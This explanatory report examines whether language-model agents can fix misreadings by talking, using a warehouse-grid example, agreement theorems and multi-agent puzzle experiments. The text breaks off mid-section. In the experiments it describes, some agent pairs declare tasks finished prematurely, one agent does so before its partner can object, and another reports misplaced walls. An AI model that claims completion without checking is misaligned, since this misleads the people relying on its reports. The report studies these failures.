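# Whether AI agents can resolve misinterpretations by talking and persuading, or only entrench them

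## What is a misinterpretation between AI agents, and what counts as resolving it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task, usually with tools, its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The tools turn some of that text into action, so a line in the right format sends an email, moves money or changes a file. Developers increasingly build systems of several agents, in which one plans and others carry out the steps, or specialists exchange intermediate results. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists web navigation, software engineering and office automation among the jobs these systems already do. The agents often coordinate in ordinary language, which they can misread.

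An agent works from its context, which is the text it can read when it produces its next message. The context holds its instructions, earlier messages, the results of its tool calls and any notes it has stored. The model computes many intermediate numerical states while composing a message, but usually the other agent receives only the words. This is true even when both agents run on the same model, because each interprets the other's words using its own context.

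Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) that agents built from the same base model can come to use a term differently because of further training, different standing instructions or separate updates. In their example, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent means any case that raises a concern, but the execution agent takes it to mean only severe ones, the system misses real threats while both agents act as if they were enforcing the same policy.

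*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the intended task to the message, then to the receiver's reconstruction of the task, and finally to its action. The receiver can fail by reconstructing the wrong task or by carrying out the right one badly. To tell these failures apart, the researchers show a receiving model the message and ask which of several tasks the sender wants done. The options are a reworded version of the intended task, some near misses, and "none of these". They ask six times with the options shuffled, and have the model carry out the task in a separate run where it never sees the options. Misreadings were rare overall, but their rate on the same messages differed by a factor of 4 to 13 between receiving models. The method also makes it possible to say what an agent "takes a message to mean" without making claims about its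 inner life.

### Two agents and a grid

Two AI agents, a dispatcher and a driver, work in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of five rows and five columns. The dispatcher has the warehouse's order sheet, and the driver controls a cart. The sheet puts a parcel at (2,3), with the row given first. The instructions given to the dispatcher number the rows from the top, as the warehouse and spreadsheets do, but those given to the driver number them from the bottom, as on a graph. The dispatcher tells the driver to "go to (2,3)".

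| Row, as the dispatcher counts | Row, as the driver counts | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | |
| 2 | 4 | the parcel |
| 3 | 3 | |
| 4 | 2 | where the driver stops |
| 5 | 1 | |

A misinterpretation occurs when the receiver takes a message to mean something other than what the sender meant, in a way that affects the outcome. Abbaschian (2026) formalizes this idea in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. If M is the meaning the speaker sought to convey and M̂ is the meaning the listener reconstructed, a misunderstanding exists when d(M, M̂) ≥ τ, where d measures how far apart the two meanings are and τ is the point at which the gap would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. A misunderstanding can therefore exist even if nobody notices it. If two agents number the rows of a five-row grid from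 opposite ends, "go to (3,3)" causes no misunderstanding, because row 3 is the middle row in both numberings. The numberings still conflict, but the agents can't discover this by testing them only on the middle row.

Two other problems can look like misinterpretation from outside. In a disagreement, the driver understands which cell the dispatcher means but doubts that the parcel is there, perhaps because its log shows that the parcel was collected that morning. Abbaschian excludes such cases because the listener has understood the message and then rejected it. In a shared error, both agents count from the top and believe the parcel is at (2,3), but the sheet is wrong and the parcel is at (2,4). Since the agents agree, there is no difference for a conversation to uncover, and the correction has to come from somewhere else.

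People often confuse the three because a misinterpretation can look like a dispute about a fact. The driver and the dispatcher number the cells differently, so when the driver arrives at its cell and reports "no parcel at (2,3)", the dispatcher replies that the sheet shows one at (2,3). More evidence of the same kind will not settle this, because each agent will interpret it using its own numbering.

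### Grounding and repair

People constantly misunderstand one another but mostly get by, because conversation gives them ways to catch misunderstandings. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this process grounding. The parties try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and then the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" He has not yet succeeded in asking his question, because they have not established that she understood it. She answers no only after he says "yeah".

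Evidence of understanding varies in strength. A bare "okay" from the driver shows only that it has interpreted the message in some way. Repeating the message back seems stronger, and Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries did this with over 70% of the numbers that operators gave them. Repetition is the right check for a telephone number because the digits are the whole content. But on the grid, a driver that answers "(2,3), on my way" has repeated the message exactly and will still miss the parcel. The driver would expose the mismatch by using another technique on Clark and Brennan's list, an alternative description such as "the cell second from the bottom wall?"

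Which techniques people use depends on how much effort they take, and that varies with the medium. Of the media Clark and Brennan compare, email is the most similar to messages between agents. The parties can reread a message and revise one before sending it, but they can't use tone of voice, gaze or timing to tell when the other is confused.

Repair is a move that detects and corrects a misunderstanding. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem in 48.5 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The three main types were signalling a problem without specifying it ("Huh?"), asking about one part ("Who?"), and offering a reading for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). People tend to use the most specific type they can. If the driver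 asks "Huh?", it will typically get a repetition of "(2,3)", which doesn't help, while asking "Row 2 from which end?" can clear up the ambiguity in one exchange. But the driver has no reason to ask, because its reading is complete and makes sense. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls it "interpretation-level misalignment" when an agent commits to one reading of an unclear request and acts on it without asking. In the paper's example, an agent takes an instruction as a request to pay overdue tickets automatically, which the user never stated.

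*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 two-person chats from a help channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system, and found that mismatched assumptions disrupted 61% of them at least once. That figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary chats, because the researchers deliberately favoured long conversations, which contain more trouble. Asking for repair helps only if someone answers, and in a subset the researchers examined more closely, 31% of explicit requests for repair went unanswered when no progress was made on the problem, against 23% elsewhere. The two groups contained only 36 and 75 requests, so the gap is suggestive at best. All of this evidence concerns people, and whether language-model agents ground and repair in the same way is a question for later experiments.

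### What creates a misreading, what worsens it, what catches it

Abbaschian draws on nine fields, from communication engineering to social psychology, and sorts eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding by what they do. Eight create a divergence in understanding. A speaker may start talking before settling on a meaning, overestimate what the listener knows, ignore the listener's viewpoint, or choose ambiguous words. A listener may take an expression to refer to the wrong thing, lack an assumption that the sentence takes for granted, draw an implication the speaker did not intend, or mistake a request for a question. Two mechanisms mainly amplify an existing divergence: a medium that loses or garbles information, and the habit of attributing a partner's odd message to the partner's character instead of its circumstances. The last, repair failure, affects only whether anyone detects and fixes a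 divergence.

The dispatcher's message fits at least three of the eight generators. It can be read two ways, it relies on a numbering the driver does not share, and the two agents take it to refer to different cells. The medium could produce the same result even if none of these applied. If the dispatcher had written "(2,3), counting from the top" and a length limit had cut off the last words, the driver would have received a usable message with changed content. *When Messages Go Wrong* warns about such communication faults, which leave a message processable but change what the next agent takes from it.

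This taxonomy is a conceptual synthesis. Abbaschian assigns the roles on theoretical grounds and does not claim to have measured how often any mechanism operates. One author coded all nine illustrative cases, six of which were constructed or stylised. The underlying evidence is about people. Independent coders might well disagree even about a grid this simple.

Still, distinguishing between producing misreadings and catching them is useful for judging whether talk helps. Better wording reduces the number of misreadings but doesn't help catch those that remain. Abbaschian notes that an AI go-between could write more clearly while removing the chance to check, and would then score as an improvement on any measure that combines the two. The scheme also shows that a correction is sent the same way as the original message and can go wrong in the same ways. If the dispatcher explains that it counts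 "from the top", and the driver's map has south at the top, the driver will misread the explanation too.

### Four endings, and a test

In Abbaschian's scheme, a misunderstanding ends in one of three states: undetected, detected but unresolved, or detected and resolved. These states do not quite cover what can happen on the grid once the agents start to argue.

The driver might repair the misreading by reporting an empty cell, asking which way the dispatcher counts, and moving up two rows once it learns the answer. Sometimes the evidence appears without anyone asking. In one of the Ubuntu chats, a user thought the word "try" in a helper's message was part of the command, and seven turns later the computer's error message revealed the mistake.

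The mismatch can also go unnoticed. Suppose the driver stops at a cell that holds a different parcel, loads it, and reports success, so the dispatcher closes the order. Yang and colleagues allow for this case, in which a wrong interpretation passes the check. Abbaschian cites a human example, the 1977 Tenerife runway collision, which killed 583 people. A captain reported that he was now at takeoff, meaning that his aircraft had begun its run, but the controller thought he was reporting his position.

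Less dramatic cases may be common. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) is about recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. Their maps differ slightly, and neither can show the other their map. For each expression that referred to a landmark, a language model labelled which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener thought the speaker meant. Abbaschian's summary of the results, which cover roughly 13,000 expressions, is that the two people could seem to understand each other while talking about different things, especially where one map showed more copies of a landmark than the other. Abbaschian treats the finding as suggestive because a model did the labelling.

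In the third ending, the agents notice the clash and one persuades the other. The driver insists that its map explicitly numbers rows from the bottom and that it is standing in (2,3). The dispatcher gives way and writes the driver's numbering into its notes. The two now understand each other, but both look for the parcel in the wrong place. If the dispatcher had persuaded the driver instead, the driver would have found it. Schoenegger and colleagues outline a deliberate version of this for restoring a disputed term, in which the agent with more settled verdicts on the term sets its meaning and a new test confirms that the two agree. That test only checks whether the agents agree, so they would pass it whether they settled on the driver's numbering or the warehouse's.

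The fourth ending is a compromise. Neither agent yields, so they settle on row 3, the only row they both give the same number, but the parcel is not there either.

In this report, persuasion means a message from one agent that causes another to change its answer or reading, whether or not the change is an improvement. Entrenchment means that a misreading or error becomes more widely held, or harder to reverse, because agents discussed it. The third ending is an example of both. The dispatcher's notes now carry the wrong numbering into the next order, and another agent that reads the log will see that two agents agreed on it. The discussion changed the dispatcher's context but not its underlying model. Changing the model would require retraining, which is a different remedy with its own drawbacks.

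Success must therefore be measured against the meaning the instruction had when it first entered the exchange, here the warehouse's meaning, rather than by agreement or the sender's current opinion. Abbaschian's formula for successful repair compares the listener's new reading with the speaker's intended meaning, but lets that intended meaning change from turn to turn. Read literally, it would count the dispatcher giving in as a repair.

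From here on, discussion counts as resolving a misreading only if the agents end with the intended meaning more often than they would have without talking. In a hypothetical set of 100 deliveries, the driver would have picked the intended cell 60 times without discussion. After discussion, every pair agrees. Of the 40 drivers that were wrong, 20 have switched to the right cell, but mistaken dispatchers have talked 25 of the 60 correct drivers into choosing the wrong one. That leaves 55 correct deliveries, five fewer than without discussion. For a fair comparison, the driver working alone should get as many attempts as the one that talks, since an agent that rereads the message may catch its own mistake.

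## When does exchanging views lead reasoners to agree, and when is the agreement false?

Since the 1970s, economists and computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, idealised reasoners who tell each other their opinions must end up agreeing. One of those assumptions concerns what the messages mean.

The reasoners in these proofs are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every way the world might be. When it learns something, it drops the possibilities it can rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get its posterior. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows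 it, and so on without end.

To see why, suppose the warehouse has an aisle of four bays, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and a parcel is equally likely to be in any of them. The question is whether it is in an end bay (1 or 4). The dispatcher's records show only which half of the aisle holds the parcel, so the dispatcher can tell {1,2} from {3,4}. The driver has a camera on bay 4, so it can tell {1,2,3} from {4}. An agent's partition is this division of the possibilities into groups that it can tell apart.

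If the dispatcher's posterior p and the driver's posterior q are common knowledge, then there is a set of states that is made up of whole groups from the dispatcher's partition and also of whole groups from the driver's, and the posteriors are p and q throughout it. The event has probability p in each of the dispatcher's groups in this set, so it has probability p across the whole set. The same argument with the driver's groups gives q. The event has only one probability across the set, so p = q.

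### Announcing opinions in turn

Let the parcel be in bay 1. Before they talk, the dispatcher gives "end bay" a probability of 1/2 and the driver gives it 1/3. They can differ because these numbers are not yet common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate a result they proved in 1982: if two such reasoners announce their posteriors in turn, they reach agreement after finitely many announcements. The listener drops every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. If the listener could not tell apart the states in Q(ω), and p_A(ω) is what the speaker would announce in state ω, the listener is left with

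Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : p_A(ω′) = p_A(ω)}.

With finitely many states the dropping has to stop, and from then on the posteriors are common knowledge.

In the aisle, the dispatcher opens with 1/2. Each half contains one end bay and one middle bay, so it would have announced 1/2 in either case and the driver learns nothing. The driver announces 1/3. It would have announced 1 if it had seen the parcel in bay 4, so the dispatcher rules out that bay. The dispatcher still has {1,2} and announces 1/2 again. If its records had pointed to the right half, it would now be left with only bay 3 and would have announced 0. The driver therefore rules out bay 3 and announces 1/2. Both now know that the parcel is in bay 1 or bay 2.

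If the parcel had been in bay 3, the announcements would have been 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0, and both agents would have known the exact bay, which neither could have found alone.

### The same numbers, misread

Suppose the parcel is in bay 1 again, but the driver wrongly believes that the dispatcher's records show only whether the bay is odd, {1,3}, or even, {2,4}.

| Speaker | Announces | Bays left for a driver that reads the records correctly | Bays left for the mistaken driver |
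|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Driver | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Dispatcher | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Driver | 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

The agents announce the same numbers and agree on 1/2, but the driver now thinks the parcel is in bay 1 or bay 3.

This would happen wherever the parcel was. The driver has in effect swapped bays 2 and 3. Both are middle bays outside its camera's view, so the swap changes none of the announcements, and the agents could discuss this question forever without finding the mistake. A question that treats bays 2 and 3 differently, such as whether the parcel is in the left half, would expose it. The dispatcher would answer 1, but the mistaken driver would have expected 1/2.

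The agreed probability is correct in every case, so the error may seem harmless, but the driver still has to fetch the parcel. Suppose that it goes to the bay it thinks likeliest and picks at random when there is a tie. Its chances of going to the right bay are:

| The driver's situation | Parcel in 1 | In 2 | In 3 | In 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 50% |
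| Talks, reads the records correctly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Talks, wrongly sure that they go by odd and even | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Talks, thinks either system equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 62.5% |

In this toy case, talking leads to a much better result than not talking when the driver understands the messages, and a worse one when the driver is sure of the wrong reading. The two agents agree on the probability in both cases. The last row shows that a driver that doubts its reading still gains from talking, which I think is the most interesting finding.

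It hears the same numbers, which leave bays 1 and 2 on one reading and bays 1 and 3 on the other, so it tries bay 1 first. Unlike the mistaken driver, it also has a reason to ask how the records work.

The agreement theorems assume that agents understand each other's messages. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if agents do not know each other's partitions, messages between them are "useless", because neither can tell what to conclude from them. The usual solution is to include the agents' knowledge in the description of each possible world, so that each agent can work out what the other would know, and therefore say, in every world. This makes the mathematics consistent, but because it assumes understanding, reaching agreement can't show that the agents understood each other.

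Standard logics for several agents let them differ over whether a statement is true but not over what it means, as *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (2014) observes. Work on ambiguity drops this assumption of shared meaning. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) showed that once agents can interpret statements differently, they can agree to disagree even with a common prior. In an example from *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022), Ann and Bob use different cut-offs for "extreme" temperatures. If Ann's upper cut-off is 30 degrees and Bob's is 35, both can read 32 degrees on the same thermometer, and Ann will be certain that the temperature is extreme while Bob is certain that it is not.

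Aaronson suggests that a common prior would eliminate such cases, since it would include shared probabilities for every way of parsing an ambiguous sentence. The two positions are compatible, because a driver that gives both record systems a reasonable probability is close to what Aaronson describes, while the mistaken driver gives the true system zero probability. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out which errors agents can make in processing information and still be unable to agree to disagree. One condition is that agents be "nondeluded", meaning that they never rule out the true state. The mistaken driver rules out the true state whenever the parcel is in bay 2 or 3.

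### What a record of the conversation can show

Someone who reads only the announced numbers can infer very little from them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that almost any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational Bayesians. In one example they construct, the agents announce 1/4 a total of four times, then both move to 3/4. Each repeated number is informative because it rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain. Two agents that announce the same number may therefore still be able to learn from each other.

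The exception is when one agent announces a probability of 0 or 1. The other must then agree immediately, because a rational agent that is certain has in effect claimed a proof. In a model where everyone shares the same meanings, a refusal to agree shows that somebody is irrational. The example of Ann and Bob suggests that the two agents may instead be answering different questions. A flat contradiction between two confident agents is therefore a good reason to check what their words mean, but the mistaken driver and the dispatcher never contradict each other while they discuss end bays. When agents exchange reasons as well as numbers, a reader has more to check, though the reasons can be misread too.

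### Why confirmations do not close the gap

Agents might try to reach a shared understanding by confirming each message. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the coordinated attack problem to analyse the limits of this approach. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that B received the message. B sends an acknowledgement, but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

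No number of acknowledgements can guarantee that the generals attack together. If a plan did guarantee this after some number of delivered messages, the general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived. The other general would then have to attack even if it hadn't arrived, so the plan would also work with one fewer message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but a plan with no messages can't work because B would never have heard of the attack.

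Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of "A knows that B knows", and each delivered message adds at most one. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, agents gain no common knowledge by communicating that they would not have gained without it. Guaranteed delivery is not always enough. If a message arrives either at once or after ε seconds, and nobody can tell which, each further level takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge.

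In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) modeled the problem as a game in which two players must coordinate but only one learns which of two situations they are in. Even when a very long chain of "i knows that j knows" is true, the players' strategic position is very different from what it would be with common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later analysis, found that this conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players.

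People and computers coordinate over imperfect channels all the time, because few tasks require guaranteed, simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses note that the generals could make a joint attack very likely. If the enemy captures each messenger with probability 1/10, independently, General A can send five and attack whether or not any get through, and will attack alone once in 100,000 times. Other tasks require only that everyone learns a fact within some time window, or eventually. The driver and the dispatcher don't have to act at the same moment, and if a confirmation goes missing, the dispatcher can send the order again.

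Sometimes the extra levels do matter. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realises that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

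Common knowledge is easier to reach when agents work from a shared log. Halpern and Moses observe that when processors draw all their knowledge from a common memory, whatever one knows is common knowledge. But the dispatcher and the driver could both see "(2,3)" in the log, and know that the other sees it, while still counting the rows from opposite ends. Confirming that the message arrived would not fix this, even on a perfect channel. Halpern and Moses describe another route to common knowledge, which is to give every processor the information before it joins the system. An instruction that numbers the rows for all agents, and tells them that all have received it, would work this way.

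### What talking achieves when meanings are shared

Aaronson found that two agents with a common prior can approximately agree without an extremely long conversation, contrary to his initial conjecture. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. Agreeing within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, and agreeing within 1/10 with probability 9/10 takes at most 1,000. The messages can be as crude as "high", "medium" or "low", though the bound then has a larger constant. Computation is a greater obstacle. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that quantity is 262,144 even at the looser of those two settings.

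The proof also provides the best argument for dialogue, because it shows that the agents approach agreement by combining what each of them privately knows. After one agent announces an estimate and the other updates on it, the listener's average squared error is lower than the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. So while the probability that they disagree by more than ε is above δ, each message reduces the error by more than δε². Since the error starts no higher than 1, this can happen only a limited number of times. In the aisle example, the average squared error about whether the parcel is in an end bay falls from 1/4 for the dispatcher's first estimate to 1/6 for the driver's reply and 1/8 for the dispatcher's next announcement.

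Aaronson extends the result to larger groups, as long as messages can get from any member to any other. Each member still has to work out what the others' estimates imply, not just follow the majority.

These averages are over the agents' shared prior, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is "common and correct". If both agents trust the same faulty order sheet, they can follow the procedure perfectly and still agree on the wrong bay. Agreement alone is also easy to reach. Aaronson remarks that two agents that ignored their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message.

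Ordinary conversation differs greatly from this model. In another of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, after hearing his estimate, says 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. People who argue rarely expect the other person's next estimate to match their own.

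Even honest agents who understand each other perfectly can agree too early. Suppose the driver loses its camera but has records that correctly separate odd bays from even ones. The dispatcher knows the parcel is in the left half, and the driver knows it is in an odd bay. Each puts the probability of an end bay at 1/2, and would have done so wherever the parcel was, so announcing these probabilities reveals nothing. They agree immediately, although their combined information shows that the parcel is in bay 1. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* draws the same distinction between exchanging probabilities and pooling all the information behind them.

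*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition called rectangle substitutes, under which agreement brings accuracy. Roughly, each agent's information must be less useful the more one already knows of the other's. Agents that meet this condition can get within ε of accuracy by exchanging on the order of 1/ε³ bits. The two sets of records fail it because each is useless for this question without the other.

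Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* extends bounds like Aaronson's from one estimate to several at once. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that tell each other which action they expect to be best. It shows that the value of reaching agreement can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication, and that conditions such as rectangle substitutes cover only problems solvable with a fixed number of bits. Its own protocol works under strictly weaker assumptions.

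The agents in the aisle example can avoid agreeing too early by sending their evidence along with their estimates. Once the dispatcher says "left half" and the driver says "odd bay", both know where the parcel is, as long as they number the bays from the same end.

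## Do language-model agents notice and repair misreadings by talking?

Two agents can pool their evidence only if each describes its share in terms the other reads correctly. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models can do this, mostly with split-view tasks, in which two agents each get part of the information needed to solve a puzzle and then talk. If a single agent with all the information solves the puzzle but the pair does not, the failure must come from the exchange rather than the puzzle's difficulty.

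Neither agent's half of the information contains the answer, so the two must talk to have a chance of finding it. The experiments therefore measure how far a pair falls short of a single agent that sees everything. A pair can fall short because one agent misreads the other, but also because an agent leaves out a fact its partner needs, or receives every fact and reasons badly.

### Mazes cut in half

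In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. They gave each of two agents a copy of the maze with about half the cells replaced by question marks, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, but they could describe the maze however they liked. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it under many numbering schemes so that a pair would not lose points for choosing an unusual one. The score depended on how much of the distance to the goal the route covered.

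Each model attempted 100 mazes with the full map, 100 as a single agent with both half-maps, and 100 in conversation with a copy of itself. About half the models solved nearly every maze from the full map. About a third did significantly worse when a single agent had to merge the two halves, and almost all did worse when they had to talk to a copy. The losses were especially large for small models trained to imitate bigger ones, such as gpt-5-nano.

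Identical copies of a model don't always share conventions. In one exchange between two copies of xAI's grok-3, the first agent gave coordinates with the row first without saying so, and the second read them with the column first. The first agent could see that (1,2) was open, but the second took (1,2) to mean a different cell, which was a wall on its map. Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) did not expose the mismatch, because those coordinates refer to the same cells under either reading. The middle row of the warehouse grid keeps a conflict from being noticed in the same way.

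How a conversation opens seems to make a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini can both solve these mazes alone, but when each is paired with a copy of itself, o3 does far better. It opens by setting out a coordinate scheme, stating where the start is, and asking for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini explains what the map symbols mean and little else. Davidson and colleagues labelled a large sample of conversations for signs of grounding, such as agreeing on the start and the goal, and found that these correlated with better scores even after controlling for model family and path length. They also ran a relay test, in which a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of weaker models, and o3 helped less the later it was brought in.

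The same study contains a successful repair. When grok-3-mini proposed moving from (1,2) to (2,2), Google's gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini kept to its proposal, went over the map information again and asked whether the other agent agreed. Gemini-2.5-flash then found its own mistake. The objection had made it clear to both agents that something was wrong, whereas the two copies of grok-3 had no such signal because their endpoints matched.

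### What a partner costs

Mazes might be a special case, since they depend so heavily on coordinates. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 tasks and 11 models, with 50 runs of each combination. They define the collaboration tax on a model M at a task T as

tax(M, T) = s_alone(M, T) − s_pair(M, T),

where s_alone is the average score of one agent with all the information and s_pair is the average score of two copies that hold part of it each. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 with a copy of itself pays a tax of 0.3.

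The tasks fall into three families, chosen because each gives agents a different way to misunderstand one another. In spatial tasks, such as mazes and street maps, the agents need a common reference frame (an origin, directions and an order for the axes). In relational tasks, such as questions about a family tree, the agents may use different names for the same thing or relation. In constraint tasks, such as seating plans and meeting schedules, the agents have to index the items and slots the same way.

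| Average score of the eleven models | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all the information merged | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one partial view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

All eleven models lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. The average loss, as a share of the solo score, was 44% on spatial tasks, 24% on the remaining tasks and 15% on constraint tasks. The middle row of the table comes from a control in which one agent receives the same two partial views as the pair and has to merge them alone. This lowers the score only slightly. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appears only when the two views belong to different agents, which is good evidence that merging is not the main difficulty.

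The tax also fell as models became more capable. OpenAI's gpt-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair, a loss of about 6%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.945 to 0.869, a loss of about 8%. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo performance, and two copies of gpt-4.1-nano averaged 0.352. On constraint tasks, pairs of Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, outscored the single agent. Sun and colleagues report that the capability ordering has no exceptions, but they seem to rank the models by their overall results in the same experiment, which would make a smooth progression less surprising.

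The method also works less well for weaker models, because it relies on a single agent being able to solve the tasks when given all the information. gpt-4o-mini averaged only 0.575 in that condition, so its failures in pairs probably come from both poor communication and poor problem-solving.

Only 4% of completed conversations reached the limit of 50 exchanges. In the rest, an agent declared the task finished. Most wrong answers therefore came from pairs that stopped looking for a better answer before reaching the limit.

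### Where the conversations break down

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failures in its own words, clustered the descriptions into 16 themes, and grouped the themes into four stages of a conversation. A judge model then looked for four things in every conversation between identical copies:

- **Sourced claims:** everything the agents assert comes from one of their views.
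- **Questions:** at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- **A combined picture:** before the decisive claim, an agent writes out what the two views show together.
- **Recomputation:** the agent that receives an answer works it out again before either ends the conversation.

Sun and colleagues call the sourcing of claims "grounding", which is narrower than what Clark and Brennan meant by the word.

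The failures can be obvious. In a logic puzzle, two copies of gpt-4o-mini spent seven messages stating clues without asking for any, and got 1 of 12 cells right. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step of a maze and then ended the conversation. On another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through (3,4), and declared the task finished in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

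Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a less visible mistake while planning a route across a street map of seven rows and seven columns. Only the second agent could see the walls, and it swapped rows and columns when reporting them. It placed walls at (1,3), (4,2) and four other cells where its own map had none, instead of at (3,1), (2,4) and so on. The first agent corrected some coordinates in its next message but did not question the walls. The agents asked questions, wrote out a combined map and checked their route step by step, but they checked it against the misplaced walls.

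This began as a false report rather than a misreading, but like some misreadings, it went unnoticed in the conversation because the message looked fine. Only the speaker could have caught it, by checking its own map again. Human conversation generally favors this kind of self-correction, according to a finding Abbaschian recounts.

In 67% of failed conversations, at least two of the four steps were missing, and in 22% all four were. Another 13% failed despite including all four. When only one step was missing, it was usually the question. Human experts who labelled 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with the judge model's labels, but agreed less on whether an agent had really recomputed an answer.

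### Telling agents to check

If missing steps cause the failures, telling agents to take them should help. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to cite a source for every quantitative claim or mark it as assumed, ask one specific question in its second message, write out the combined picture before proposing an answer, and wait for its partner to show a recomputation before ending. With all four rules, the average score rose by 0.079 and pairs recovered 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). The researchers then removed one rule at a time.

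| Share of the tax recovered | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Without citing sources | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Without the question | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Without the combined picture | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Without recomputation | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

Recomputation contributed most, since the other three rules recovered only a tenth of the tax without it. Removing the combined picture made almost no difference overall. In relational tasks, the benefit disappeared when agents no longer had to cite their sources. The intervals are wide, up to 38 points either side for relational tasks, so the ranking of the rules within a column is tentative.

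With the rules, the average conversation fell from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, although messages grew longer, so the rules did not work by making agents talk for longer. In this comparison, which covers 31 of the tasks, the average score rose only from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score is close to gpt-4.1-nano's and far below gpt-5's, so the benefit probably comes mainly from weaker models.

Even agents that follow the rules might well miss one kind of misreading. The warehouse driver could follow all four rules and still not find the parcel. It would cite the dispatcher as its source for "(2,3)", ask a specific question such as whether the aisle is clear, write down that the parcel is at (2,3), and retrace its route to the cell it calls (2,3). No rule requires it to ask how the cells are numbered. This may partly explain why spatial tasks, which depend most on a shared reference frame, gained least.

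### When a tool reports the mistake

The agents in these puzzles had only each other to correct them. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) added feedback from the environment. It ran 400 conversations of up to 30 turns between pairs of GPT-4o agents, on four tasks. In the hardest task, one agent saw a sequence of four abstract figures called tangrams and had to describe them so that its partner could pick them out of eight. In another, the agents looked for the differences between two pictures. In a third, they filled in a grid on which one agent could place only crosses and the other only circles. In the last, one agent moved a marker across a map that only the other could see.

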